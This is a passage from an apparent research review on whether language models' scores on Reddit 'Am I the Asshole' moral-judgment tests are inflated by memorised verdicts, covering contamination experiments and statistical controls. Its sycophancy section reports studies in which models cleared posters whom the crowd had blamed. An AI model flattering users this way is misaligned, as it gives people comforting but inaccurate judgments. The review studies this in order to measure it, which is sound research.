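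### Forum threads and fact-checks

The comparison closest to forum posts is in *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026). They tested 18 models on 1,462 multiple-choice questions about 94 complete discussions from Stack Exchange, Hacker News and the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. A typical question asks how the replies to one comment divide between support and opposition. To check for contamination, Liu and colleagues compared the models' average scores on Stack Exchange threads from 2008 to 2018 (43.6%) and Hacker News threads from the first quarter of 2026 (44.9%). The models showed no sign of an advantage on the older threads.

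This is weak evidence because the two groups come from different sites as well as different years. The Stack Exchange threads are wide and shallow, with replies averaging two levels deep, while the Hacker News threads go about 13 levels deep. Either format could be easier for a model, and that difference could hide a contamination effect of several points. The later group also may not be entirely new to every model. One of the 18 models is Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data runs to January 2026, according to Anthropic.

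Remembering the threads would also have helped the models little. The models received the whole discussion with each question, and the researchers' contributors wrote the questions for the study, so the threads, unlike AITA threads, contained no answer key. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't rule out contamination. Splitting the r/ChangeMyView threads by date would have kept the site constant, although 30 threads would be a small sample.

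Fact-checking comes closer to the AITA task in one respect: the model reads a short public text and gives a verdict that people have already published. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, gave five models 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated between 2007 and 2024. Three of the four models with a known cutoff were more accurate on later claims:

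| Model | Stated cutoff | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 66.05% | 79.75% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 72.57% | 80.45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 63.33% | 68.55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | About 55% | About 55% |

A model is unlikely to be nearly 14 points better at judging claims because it hasn't seen them before, so the claims themselves must differ between the periods. Saju and colleagues took most claims up to 2020 from one dataset and the later ones from another, and they checked the credibility of the fact-checking organisation only for the later ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cutoff almost coincides with the change of source.

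The researchers offer other explanations: a claim published after the cutoff may concern an earlier event, developers may have added newer data in post-training, and models may judge a claim by how it is written. Refusals could also have affected the scores. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of claims, and its accuracy covers only the rest. If it declined to judge a larger share of the difficult claims after its cutoff than before, its accuracy on the later claims would have risen without any improvement in judgment. These factors could hide a sizeable benefit from having seen the older fact-checks.

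### Well-known items and the wrong baseline

Famous items should give a sharper test because the web contains more copies of them. A model should remember them better, so any advantage on items from before the cutoff should be concentrated among the famous ones. Li, Li and Cong (2026) looked for this pattern in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, using 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. They asked four Claude models and two Qwen models for the probability of "yes" and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better.

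Li and colleagues divided the questions into three equal groups by the amount of money traded, as a measure of how well known each event was. On questions resolved by the end of 2024, all four Claude models did slightly better on the most traded group than on the least traded. On questions resolved from 30 June 2025, all four did slightly worse on the most traded group. The gap between the groups changed by 0.019 to 0.045. They conclude that prominent events are easy when a model has memorized them and hard otherwise.

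The Qwen results cast doubt on that explanation. According to Li and colleagues, both periods fall after Qwen's cutoff of October 2023, so memory should not have helped Qwen in either. Yet the gap for the larger Qwen model moved in the same direction by 0.032, more than for three of the four Claude models. Perhaps heavily traded markets had more predictable outcomes in the earlier period. Qwen's training data may also have included some of the answers, because the collection goes back to 2021 and the earliest markets may have closed before Qwen's cutoff. In either case, the pattern isn't clear evidence of memory.

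A second problem is that three of the Claude models have cutoffs later than 30 June 2025, the boundary between the periods. About 42% of the questions in the later period resolved before Sonnet 4.6's training data ended.

In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used a better control, with models that could not have known the answers. These were from ChronoGPT, a family of small models each trained only on text from before a fixed date. One test named a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked the model whether the US economy had grown at an annual rate of more than 2% in that quarter. The score was the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing scores 0.5.

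A version trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024. It could not have remembered those outcomes, so its answering habits must have happened to line up with the dates. Over the full range of quarters, models that could not have seen most of the outcomes scored as high as 0.64. Seven ordinary open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. The lowest score, 0.66, would suggest memory if the baseline were 0.5, but it is only slightly above 0.64. Six of the seven clearly outscored a control that answered each question with a version trained only on earlier text, which is good evidence that most of the ordinary models remembered something.

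The baseline problem is worse on AITA, where a model can reach a high rate of agreement with the verdicts just by knowing the genre. The right comparison is with a model that knows the genre but can't have trained on the threads.

Arunkumar and colleagues also compared how well individual versions did on outcomes from before and after their own cutoffs. This is the usual decay test, except that the cutoffs are known for certain. For the five versions with outcomes on both sides, the difference ranged from 0.19 in favour of the later outcomes to 0.12 in favour of the earlier ones, and every confidence interval included zero. The test had too few quarters to detect an effect of the size they were looking for. Researchers who find no decay on a few hundred AITA posts may also have too little data to detect it.

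### Why an instruction can't replace a date

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is much easier than collecting new items, but it does not seem to have worked on GPT-4o. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told the model to use no information from after 2010 and to predict whether US economic growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010, 98.0% for quarters between then and its real cutoff of October 2023, and 40% for quarters after the cutoff. The 40% is a rough estimate because growth figures existed for at most about eight quarters in that period, but a forecaster whose true accuracy was 98% would hardly ever do so badly.

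The instruction changed the model's task but not its weights. Even a lower score after 2010 wouldn't have shown that the model had stopped relying on recall, because it might have been imitating a less informed forecaster. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue more generally that if a model was trained on the outcome, a correct answer is compatible with both skill and recall, and its answers alone can't show how it would have done without that training. Asking a model to judge an AITA post without relying on any thread it remembers would fail for the same reason.

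Removing identifying details was also unreliable. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of company earnings calls with the names, numbers, places and dates masked. The model still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and gave the correct quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's. It also recognised a masked call by Ethan Allen, a much less prominent furniture company. Far less is written online about an ordinary family quarrel than about Apple, so masking may work better on AITA posts, but a tester can't assume it has worked just because the names are gone.

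### What else changes between two sets of moral posts

A researcher who compares scores on AITA posts from before and after a cutoff has to consider at least four other changes, some of which would lower the later score and some of which would raise it.

The first is a change in topics and norms. New posts may involve things the model knows little about, such as a quarrel over a partner's attachment to a chatbot released last month. The forum may also become harsher or more lenient. A model that learned how the forum judged posts in 2022 will then agree with its verdicts less often in 2026, even if it never trained on any of the test threads. The training cutoff does cause this drop, but through outdated general knowledge of such posts rather than the loss of memorised verdicts.

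A shift in the mix of verdicts can change the score even if the model judges just as well as before. If the share of NTA verdicts rose from 70% to 76%, a program that always answered NTA would gain six points. A similar shift more than accounts for the improvement in Claude Opus's Brier score on the prediction-market data, from 0.207 to 0.193. The part of that score that depends only on how evenly the outcomes divide between yes and no fell from 0.233 to 0.215. Krippendorff's alpha reduces this problem, but a change in the difficulty of the posts would still affect it.

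The people who vote may change between the two periods, for instance if Reddit starts requiring a login, and moderators may change what they remove. Deletion also affects the periods unequally, because people have had longer to delete old posts. If people judged to be at fault delete more often, the old sample will contain too many NTA posts. Many models lean towards NTA, so they would score better on the old posts, which would look just like a drop in performance after the cutoff.

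Unfinished voting would also imitate decay. Suppose for simplicity that there are two verdicts, at fault or not, and that a model matches the settled verdict on a share *a* of posts. If a share *q* of recent verdicts are still wrong, in the sense that later votes will reverse them, and these errors are unrelated to the model's own, its measured agreement becomes

$$a(1-q) + (1-a)q = a - q(2a-1)$$

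With *a* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.06, agreement falls by three points, to 72%. Zhang and colleagues found falls of about this size on fill-in-the-blank questions. Researchers can avoid this fall in agreement by recording every verdict the same length of time after its post, or by using archives that store the votes with a date.

The fourth change is that some people now use language models to write their posts. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) seems to provide the best measurement for Reddit, based on running a detector over about 2.4 million posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit. The share of Reddit posts classified as AI-generated rose from 1.31% in January 2022 to 2.45% in October 2024. On Medium and Quora, it rose from about 2% to 37–39%. The first Reddit figure predates ChatGPT, so most of it is probably false alarms, and the real increase may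 be only about one percentage point.

A share that small could hardly change an average score. But the figure is two years old and isn't specific to AITA, where an invented story can attract a large audience with little effort. Detectors also tend to miss text that a person has edited. The share among AITA posts from 2026 could be much higher, so researchers who use those posts should measure it.

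AI-written posts could raise or lower a model's score. They might be easier to judge because the story follows a familiar pattern and makes the guilty party obvious. But a model might also favour a narrator whose prose resembles its own, and so disagree more with the crowd. Like reposts, AI-written posts can also put old stories in the post-cutoff set, if a model trained on AITA produces a close copy of an old story and a user posts it under a new date. AI-written comments make the crowd's verdict less useful as a reference for human judgment.

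### Two models and two periods

A second model can separate many of these changes from contamination. The researcher needs an older model released before the first period of posts begins, and a newer one released before the second period begins, with training data that covers the first. The older model serves as a control, as in membership tests. Any change in its score can only reflect the posts, the voters or the verdicts, so the researcher subtracts that change from the change in the newer model's score.

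Let $S_{N,1}$ and $S_{N,2}$ be the newer model's agreement with the crowd in the first and second periods, and $S_{O,1}$ and $S_{O,2}$ the older model's. The difference-in-differences is

$$D = (S_{N,1} - S_{N,2}) - (S_{O,1} - S_{O,2})$$

If exposure helped the newer model, *D* should be positive. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Posts from period 1 | Posts from period 2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
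| Newer model | 78% | 71% | 7 points |
| Older model | 68% | 65% | 3 points |
| Newer model's lead | 10 points | 6 points | *D* = 4 points |

Testing only the newer model would show a drop of seven points. The older model's score also fell by three points on posts it can't have seen, so contamination can explain only four points of the newer model's drop.

Even those four points may be due to chance. Suppose each period has 1,000 posts and only one of the two models matches the crowd on 30% of them. The standard error of *D* is then about 2.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 8.7. With 4,000 posts per period, the interval narrows to 1.6 to 6.4. Russo and colleagues collected nearly that many posts a month, so a sample of that size is realistic if the researcher doesn't filter heavily.

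The design assumes that both models' scores would have changed by the same amount without contamination. This is more likely if the two models are similar in ability and come from the same developer. The assumption can fail when voting is unfinished. By the formula above, if 6% of the verdicts in the second period were still wrong, a model with a true agreement of 78% would lose 3.4 points and a model with 68% would lose 2.2. The difference-in-differences would then be 1.2 points even without contamination.

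Changing norms can cause a similar error. The newer model trained on text from the first period, so it may have learned how the forum was judging at that time without memorising any thread in the test, and *D* would include that advantage. To test for this, a researcher could repeat the comparison on retellings of the same posts. *D* should shrink if it came from recall of particular threads, as the decay did when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the programming problems, and shrink less if it came from general knowledge of the forum's recent habits, provided that the retellings keep the story and the forum's vocabulary.

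A placebo test would check the main assumption, that changes in the posts affect both models' scores equally. The researcher computes *D* for the same two models on two periods that both follow the newer model's release. Neither model can have trained on those posts, so *D* should be close to zero. If it isn't, changes in the posts affect the two models differently, and the main result isn't reliable.

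The prediction-market study comes close to this design, with Qwen in the role of the older model. These are the Brier scores of all six models, where lower is better:

| Model | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 | −0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 | −0.031 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 | −0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 | −0.019 |
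| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.264 | 0.234 | −0.030 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.231 | 0.210 | −0.021 |

Every model did better on the newer questions, including the two Qwen models, so those questions were probably easier. If the Claude models had benefited much from remembering the older outcomes, they should have improved less than Qwen. On average they improved by 0.022, almost the same as the larger Qwen model. Comparing Claude's improvement with Qwen's is more informative than looking at Claude's alone, but the late cutoffs of three Claude models and the doubt about Qwen's earliest questions weaken the result.

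None of the AITA studies by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, Cheng and colleagues, Russo and colleagues, or Li, Kang and De Bie used this design. The seven-model study included models with quite different training dates, but all its posts came from a single six-month window. The posts in Li, Kang and De Bie's study cover enough years for a comparison over time, but are too few to detect an effect of a few points.

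The posts Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected from early 2025 could serve as the first set. Llama 3.1 70B was released before these posts were written, while Anthropic's stated training period for Claude Sonnet 4.6 covers their dates. A second set, from March 2026 onwards, would be newer than both models. It would need to be selected in the same way, with the verdicts recorded after the same delay. The two models differ a great deal in ability, so the placebo test would be essential. An older Claude model would be a better match for Sonnet 4.6 if Anthropic still offered one released before 2025.

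## Experiments that put test items into the training data

Two commercial models differ in many ways besides whether they trained on certain posts, so even a careful comparison between them can't rule out other explanations for a difference in their scores. An experimenter can avoid this problem by training a model and choosing at random which test items go into its training data. The included and excluded items then differ only by chance, so if the model does much better on the included ones, exposure must be the reason.

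*LeakScale* (2026) treats contamination as an intervention because the effect of exposure is the difference between a model's scores with and without it, and an outsider sees only one of those scores.

A good experiment needs a second model, trained in the same way but without the planted test items. Comparing items within one model isn't quite enough, because training on some items can change the answers to others. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports fine-tuning three models on sets of examples in which 5% were reworded items from a reasoning test, MuSR. All three then did better on other MuSR items than versions fine-tuned only on clean examples, though in one comparison part of the gap arose because the clean version got worse.

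### The Hubble models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each combination has a standard model and a "perturbed" one, whose data also contained book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. The researchers took the questions from several well-known tests, included the correct answers, and randomly assigned most of them to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed matching documents from the web text so that these counts would be accurate. All the planted text made up 0.016% of the 500-billion-token corpus.

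Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, used the published accuracies to work out how the score depends on the number of copies, *r*:

$$\text{gain}(r) = [A_P(r) - A_S(r)] - [A_P(0) - A_S(0)]$$

Here $A_P$ and $A_S$ are the accuracies of the perturbed and standard models on the items assigned to that number of copies. The second bracket removes the small difference between the two models on items that neither had seen. The gains below are for the 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, averaged over four multiple-choice benchmarks. The last column shows how well the best of four membership tests could identify planted questions from one of these benchmarks, MMLU, in the same perturbed model.

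| Copies of each item | Gain in accuracy | Best membership test (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 0.58 |
| 4 | 7.5 points | 0.73 |
| 16 | 20.7 points | 0.94 |
| 64 | 38.0 points | 1.00 |
| 256 | 40.3 points | 1.00 |

The gain from one copy is too small to distinguish from zero. Zhang and Stadie also urge caution about the gain from four copies, because the standard model's accuracy varied by up to five points between the groups of items. With 16 or more copies, the effect is clear. The membership tests work well on items with that many copies, but they miss many items with four copies, which may already raise the score by several points.

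The gain depends on more than the number of copies. Wei and colleagues found that the larger models memorised items after fewer copies, and that the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. In the models trained on only 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the tests.

The models learned only narrowly from the planted questions. Items in WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, come in nearly identical pairs with opposite answers. The perturbed models did worse on the partner of a planted item than on items they had never seen, presumably because they repeated the memorised answer. This makes the worry about memorised verdicts in *ELEPHANT*'s paired posts more plausible. The effect could be weaker there, because those retellings change far more of the wording than the WinoGrande pairs do.

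Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded MMLU questions, and these models scored no better than chance on the originals. This is weak evidence that training on reworded questions doesn't help, because even the standard 8-billion-parameter model scored only 28% on MMLU after the same amount of training (100 billion tokens), and guessing gives 25%. Rewording did not stop the models from learning biographies. Given only a person's name, the larger model recovered personal details more accurately after training on many different wordings than after training on exact copies.

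### Earlier experiments and much larger doses

Researchers had planted test items before Hubble, mostly from classification and multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trace this work back to Magar and Schwartz, who planted a sentiment test in 2022. Jiang and colleagues planted exam questions and reading comprehension items in 2024. Oren and colleagues released contaminated models with 124 million and 1.4 billion parameters. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that they planted one of their tests once and another twice, and that methods for detecting the planted items did little better than chance. In 2025 Bordt and colleagues contaminated models of up to 1.6 billion parameters and found that the effect of contamination shrank as training continued on fresh text.

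Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether contamination has the same effect when a model has to write out a solution. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, with the solutions included. Up to about 10 copies, scores stayed near the baseline, which was close to zero. At around 100 copies, they jumped to the ceiling, a gain of nearly 100 points in many settings.

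These counts are hard to compare with Hubble's because the training sets were much smaller. One hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens, or roughly 2% of the largest model's training text. A long solution is also harder to reproduce than a multiple-choice answer, since one wrong step can make the rest wrong.

When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models' scores fell back to the baseline. Sampling the models' words more randomly also removed most of the gain at high doses, though less of it for short solutions than for long ones. An AITA label is only a few letters long, so random sampling would probably do little to stop a model from recalling a verdict.

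One copy of the test set did lower the models' loss. Almost every contaminated model predicted the MATH solutions better than Schaeffer and colleagues estimated an uncontaminated model could with unlimited training. Their estimate extrapolates far beyond the models they trained, but the comparison shows that exposure can affect predictions well before it raises a score.

### How planted items fade and return

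The Hubble team trained six more 1-billion-parameter models with the planted texts included during only part of training. By the end of training, the model given the texts only in the first quarter showed no sign of having memorised them, while the model given them only in the last quarter had memorised more than the model given them throughout.

Scores can follow the same course. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers continued pre-training existing models on data with five copies of mathematics and programming tests near the start. The mathematics score of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters rose sharply when the test appeared in the data, then fell back to the level of a matching model trained without the tests. Fine-tuning on the task restored part of the advantage, and the gap reached 4% in the smallest model, which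 had 0.5 billion parameters. A model may therefore retain something from a text it seems to have forgotten. Wei and colleagues likewise regard their own tests as a lower bound on what a model has memorised.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that later training can also make contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved predictions in models with fewer than 10 planted copies but worsened them in models with more. Further pre-training on fresh text also worsened predictions, starting at about 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at one copy for a 93-million-parameter model. They trained only one model for each setting, so the exact thresholds may not be reliable.

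Exposure to test items during fine-tuning can raise scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on clean examples plus three copies each of six whole benchmarks. It averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% when fine-tuned on clean examples alone. The benchmark items made up over a quarter of the tuning data, a much larger share than in any of the Hubble models.

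This matters for time splits because if a post written after a model's stated cutoff enters the training data, it most likely does so during post-training, when little further training remains to weaken its effect. The posts that a time split wrongly treats as unseen may therefore be rare but unusually well memorized.

### Planted news and adjusted scores

Zhang and Stadie ran their own insertion experiment to test ways of measuring contamination from outside. They further trained two copies of a 35-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same 95 million tokens. The text included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One model's documents reported the outcomes, while the other's were the same documents with the outcomes removed. The number of document copies per question varied randomly from 0 to 64. The documents with outcomes gave the answers without reproducing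 the test, much as a newspaper might retell an AITA story.

The informed twin had no measurable advantage on questions with zero copies. Its Brier score was better by about 0.01 after one copy, 0.04 after 16 and 0.063 after 64. Zhang and Stadie describe the effect as a pull towards the outcome. If *H* is the forecast that the model would have made without the leaked information, *Y* is the outcome and *w* is the strength of the pull, the new forecast is

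$$P = (1-w)H + wY$$

If memory of the outcome $Y$ moves a model's forecast a fraction *w* of the way from $H$ to $Y$, the squared error falls from $(H-Y)^2$ to $(1-w)^2(H-Y)^2$. Even a partial memory can therefore reduce the error a great deal. Suppose the model would have given a 40% chance to an event that did happen. With *w* = 0.5, its forecast rises to 70% and its squared error falls by three quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09.

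The gain also varied with question difficulty. With 64 copies, it was 0.010 on the fifth of questions where the uninformed twin was most accurate and 0.128 on the fifth where it was least accurate. The pull was weakest on the hardest questions, but the gain was larger there because there was much more error to remove.

Scores alone can't show how large the effect is. Zhang and Stadie prove that a model with an average Brier score of 0.15 could owe anything from nothing to 0.85 to leakage, unless the researcher brings in outside information. They propose two ways of estimating the effect:

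- Look for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff. Ordinary knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memory of outcomes should stop there.
- Use a clean model as a control, as in the difference-in-differences described earlier.

They also ask the same question in several wordings and check whether the forecasts and remaining errors follow the pattern a partial pull would produce. This check can only detect leakage, and to make it work on the twins, they had to calibrate the forecasts and subtract the uninformed twin's result.

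The jump correctly located the planted outcomes but overstated their effect. The jump was 0.052 in the informed twin and 0.012 in the other, while the true average gain on the questions in the experiment was 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the informed twin began to lean towards "no" everywhere. This hurt its performance after the cutoff, where "yes" was more common. A model trained on thousands of AITA threads could acquire a similar lean towards NTA, which would affect its verdicts on posts outside its training data.

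When the effect *B* is known for the whole set of test items, the correction is simple:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{measured score} - B$$

In the invented example from the previous section, the newer model matched the crowd on 78% of the earlier posts and the difference-in-differences was four points, so its adjusted score would be 74%. A poorly matched clean model can distort the correction. Using the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the clean model for Qwen3.5 raised the estimated leakage from 0.020 to 0.055.

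On real programming problems, Zhang and Stadie found jumps of 9.0 points for a version of GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the models' own cutoffs. They did not convert these jumps into adjusted scores. For that GPT-4o version, plausible ways of extending the estimate to all the older problems gave corrections from −10.5 to +17.2 points. They found no significant leakage when they compared five newer models on forecasting questions, but their method could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098, so it could have missed leakage as large as the 0.024 they had planted.

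### From planted questions to Reddit threads

The experiments differ in what they planted and when, which helps explain why similar numbers of copies had such different effects:

| Experiment | Parameters | Copies | What the researchers planted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 to 256, throughout pre-training | Questions with answers | 1 to 40 points |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 34 to 344 million | 1 to 3,162, in pre-training | Problems with solutions | Little up to 10 copies; ceiling at about 100 |
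| *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* | 0.5 and 1.5 billion | 5, early in further pre-training | Test sets, presumably with answers | None lasting; up to 4% after fine-tuning |
| *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* | 7 billion | 3, in fine-tuning | Whole benchmarks, with answers | 10.8 points |
| Zhang and Stadie | 35 billion | 1 to 64, in further training | Reports of outcomes, without the questions | Brier score better by 0.01 to 0.06 |

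Hubble's gain of about one point is the best available estimate for an AITA thread that appears once in pre-training. At that rate, if a tenth of the posts in a test had appeared once, the average score would rise by only about 0.1 points. Commercial models are much larger than Hubble's, which should make them remember more, but they also train on far more text. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble corpus. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

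One copy of a thread may also have a larger effect than one copy of an exam question. The posts in the seven-model study had an average of 44 comments, so a single copy of a page could contain the same verdict dozens of times. None of these experiments varied how often an answer appears within one document.

If dozens of sites copied the thread of a famous post, including its verdict, the Hubble results suggest a gain of tens of points on that post. A few such posts would hardly change the average over a thousand, but a test built from top-rated posts, like the one by Li, Kang and De Bie, could contain many. Some of the copies would be retellings, and the evidence on those is mixed. Rewording prevented recall of mathematics solutions but not of biographical details or news outcomes. A verdict is a short fact attached to a distinctive story, so it is probably more like the biographical details.

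All the experiments in the table used questions with one right answer. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) comes closest to testing opinion. It studies programs trained to predict how people rate image captions. Some test samples also appeared in the training data, so the researchers retrained one program without them. On the duplicated samples, the original version's lead over the retrained one in agreement with human ratings grew from 2.5 to 10.4 points with repeated passes through the data. On the other samples, the two versions stayed within half a point of each other. A model can evidently memorise people's judgments as well as facts, but these were specialised programs trained directly on ratings.

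None of these experiments planted moral dilemmas, but the design in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) could be adapted to do so. It plants four copies each of 200 reading-comprehension items, holds back another 200, and compares exact text, paraphrases, shuffled words and answers alone. A version for AITA could compare the story alone, the story with its verdict, the full thread and a retelling. The posts should be newer than the base model's release. Otherwise, the model may already have trained on them, and the experiment might measure only the effect of additional copies.

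## How contamination would distort tests of moral reasoning

A model that recalls the answers to a mathematics test looks better at mathematics than it is. An AITA dilemma, however, has no agreed right answer, only the verdict of the readers who happened to vote. A model that recalls the verdicts appears to judge more like those readers, which is an improvement only if they judged well. Recall can also raise a model's score on one measure of moral behaviour and lower it on another.

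The way researchers calculate each measure shows which way contamination would probably distort it. The size of the distortion depends on how many verdicts the model recalls, and nobody has published that number for a commercial model.

### Agreement with the crowd

Let *r* be the share of test posts whose verdict the model recalls and repeats, and let *a* be its agreement with the crowd on the rest. The agreement that a researcher observes is

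$$S = (1-r)a + r$$

If *a* is 70% and *r* is 10%, the observed agreement is 73%, so recall has added three points. These numbers are illustrative. Solving for *a* gives the agreement on unseen posts that would lie behind an observed 73%:

| Share of verdicts recalled | Agreement on the other posts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 73.0% |
| 5% | 71.6% |
| 10% | 70.0% |
| 20% | 66.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% |

All of these are below the 76.4% that a program would have scored in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's seven-model study by always answering NTA. Raw agreement is therefore a poor measure even without contamination, and it also hides recall. If the program recalled the verdicts on 10% of posts and answered NTA to the rest, its overall agreement would rise only from 76.4% to 78.8%, but its agreement on posts where the crowd chose another label would rise from zero to 10%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance,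 would rise by about 0.2. Correcting for chance is still right, but it makes a measure more sensitive to recall, because recall supplies the rarer verdicts that a lean towards NTA misses.

Recall of the crowd's verdicts could have inflated GPT-4's alpha of 0.34 in that study, but it would not explain the negative alphas of Llama 2 and Mistral. If either of those two models recalled any verdicts, it disagreed with the crowd on the remaining posts even more than the study found.

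Recall can also make a model's answers differ more from the commenters' if the researcher compares how the two are distributed, as Russo and colleagues did. Suppose 60% of commenters found the narrator's conduct acceptable, and the model would have divided its repeated answers the same way without recall. If it recalls the official verdict that the conduct was acceptable and gives it every time, the gap grows from zero to 40 points. Recall could explain part of the large gap that Russo and colleagues found on divisive dilemmas, but a strong default answer is a more likely explanation because the models read retellings of the posts.

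### Sycophancy

In the first version of their study, Cheng and colleagues found that eight models cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the crowd had answered YTA. The rate for individual models ranged from 18% to 65%. A model that recalls a YTA verdict will normally repeat it, so recalled posts don't count as sycophantic. If *s* is the rate on unseen posts, the observed rate is

$$s_{\text{obs}} = (1-r)s$$

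If models recalled 10% of the verdicts, an observed rate of 42% would mean that they side with the poster on about 47% of unseen posts. Recall could therefore only have made this tendency look weaker.

A model also lowers this rate if it blames posters more readily in general. Cheng and colleagues checked for that with 2,000 posts that the crowd had judged NTA. When asked for a one-word verdict, Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared only 18% of the posters whom the crowd had blamed, but it blamed 47% of those whom the crowd had cleared. When the researchers asked for direct advice, even if critical, Llama 4 Scout cleared 8% of the blamed posters, down from 34%, but blamed 77% of the cleared ones, up from 38%. Recalling verdicts would reduce both kinds of error, so if one falls while the other rises, the model has probably just become harsher.

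In ELEPHANT's paired posts, models cleared both sides in 48% of cases, but memorized threads could have raised or lowered that figure. For example, a model might have memorized one original thread in ten. If it memorized only the label NTA and repeats it for the flipped version, the rate on the other pairs is about 42%, and the test overstates sycophancy. If it memorized which person the crowd blamed, it will judge the flipped version consistently, so the rate on the other pairs is about 53%, and the test understates sycophancy.

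### Comparisons between models

Two models could behave identically on unseen posts, each agreeing with the crowd 70% of the time and clearing 47% of the posters whom the crowd blamed, which is the measure of sycophancy. Suppose the older model came out before the test posts were written, while the newer one has memorized a tenth of the verdicts. The newer model will then score 73% on agreement and 42% on sycophancy. Its developer will seem to have made it less sycophantic, although both models would treat a user with a new problem the same way.

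Recall can also make larger models seem better at moral reasoning, because they tend to memorise more. In the one-word test by Cheng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B matched the crowd on 57% of posts and Llama 3.3 70B on 71%. When the models answered freely and GPT-4o inferred the verdict, the figures were 64% and 67%. Recall could explain why the gap was wider in the one-word test, since remembered labels would help most when the model has to produce a label. But small models may also handle one-word answers badly, and the two models were trained differently. Cheng and colleagues concluded that performance didn't depend on size.

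### Stability under rewriting

A model that recalls a story from its training data may give the same verdict on slightly different versions of it, which can look like a settled view. Adding a remark about the weather leaves nearly all the wording that could trigger the memory, whereas a full retelling removes much of it. A model that relies on recall should therefore keep its verdict after small edits and change it more often after a retelling.

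van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a pattern of this kind, with verdicts changing far more often after a change in point of view than after surface edits. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts survived the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Verdicts that blamed only the narrator flipped about 9% of the time under surface edits and under additions meant to push the blame, but 42.3% of the time under a changed point of view.

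The paper attributes the changed verdicts to narrative perspective rather than recall, and its data support that explanation. Qwen2.5 72B, which predates the posts and so couldn't have recalled them, had the highest flip rate of the four models when the point of view changed, at 30.2%, compared with 17.2% for GPT-4.1. Qwen's rate is still the highest after subtracting each model's noise floor. The direction of the changes doesn't fit recall either. A model that could no longer recall a verdict would presumably fall back on NTA, the forum's usual answer, but verdicts moved away from both YTA and NTA and towards ESH and NAH.

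Recall could not have contributed much to the flips. If a model remembers the verdicts on 10% of the posts but no longer recalls them when the posts are retold, it will judge those posts for itself and depart from the remembered verdict on perhaps 30% of them. Recall would then account for flips on 3% of all posts, whereas the observed rate was 24.3%.

### Explanations

A model may restate a commenter's argument, or it may have memorized only the verdict and generate a new argument for it. The second case is harder to detect because the argument is original.

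van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the models' explanations as "verdict-conditioned rationalizations", meaning reasons that a model fits to a verdict. They base this on how the explanations' moral vocabulary and confidence changed along with the prompt. If they are right, a well-argued explanation is little evidence that the model reasoned its way to the verdict. Their standard prompt also asked for the verdict first, so a model could state a remembered label before it had written any reasons. Asking for the reasons first would make this less direct, though a model could still write towards a verdict it remembers.

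A researcher could look for borrowed arguments by listing the points in the top comment that the post itself doesn't suggest, then counting how often the tested model makes them. A model released before the thread was posted would serve as the control.

### Partial recall and the effect of post-training

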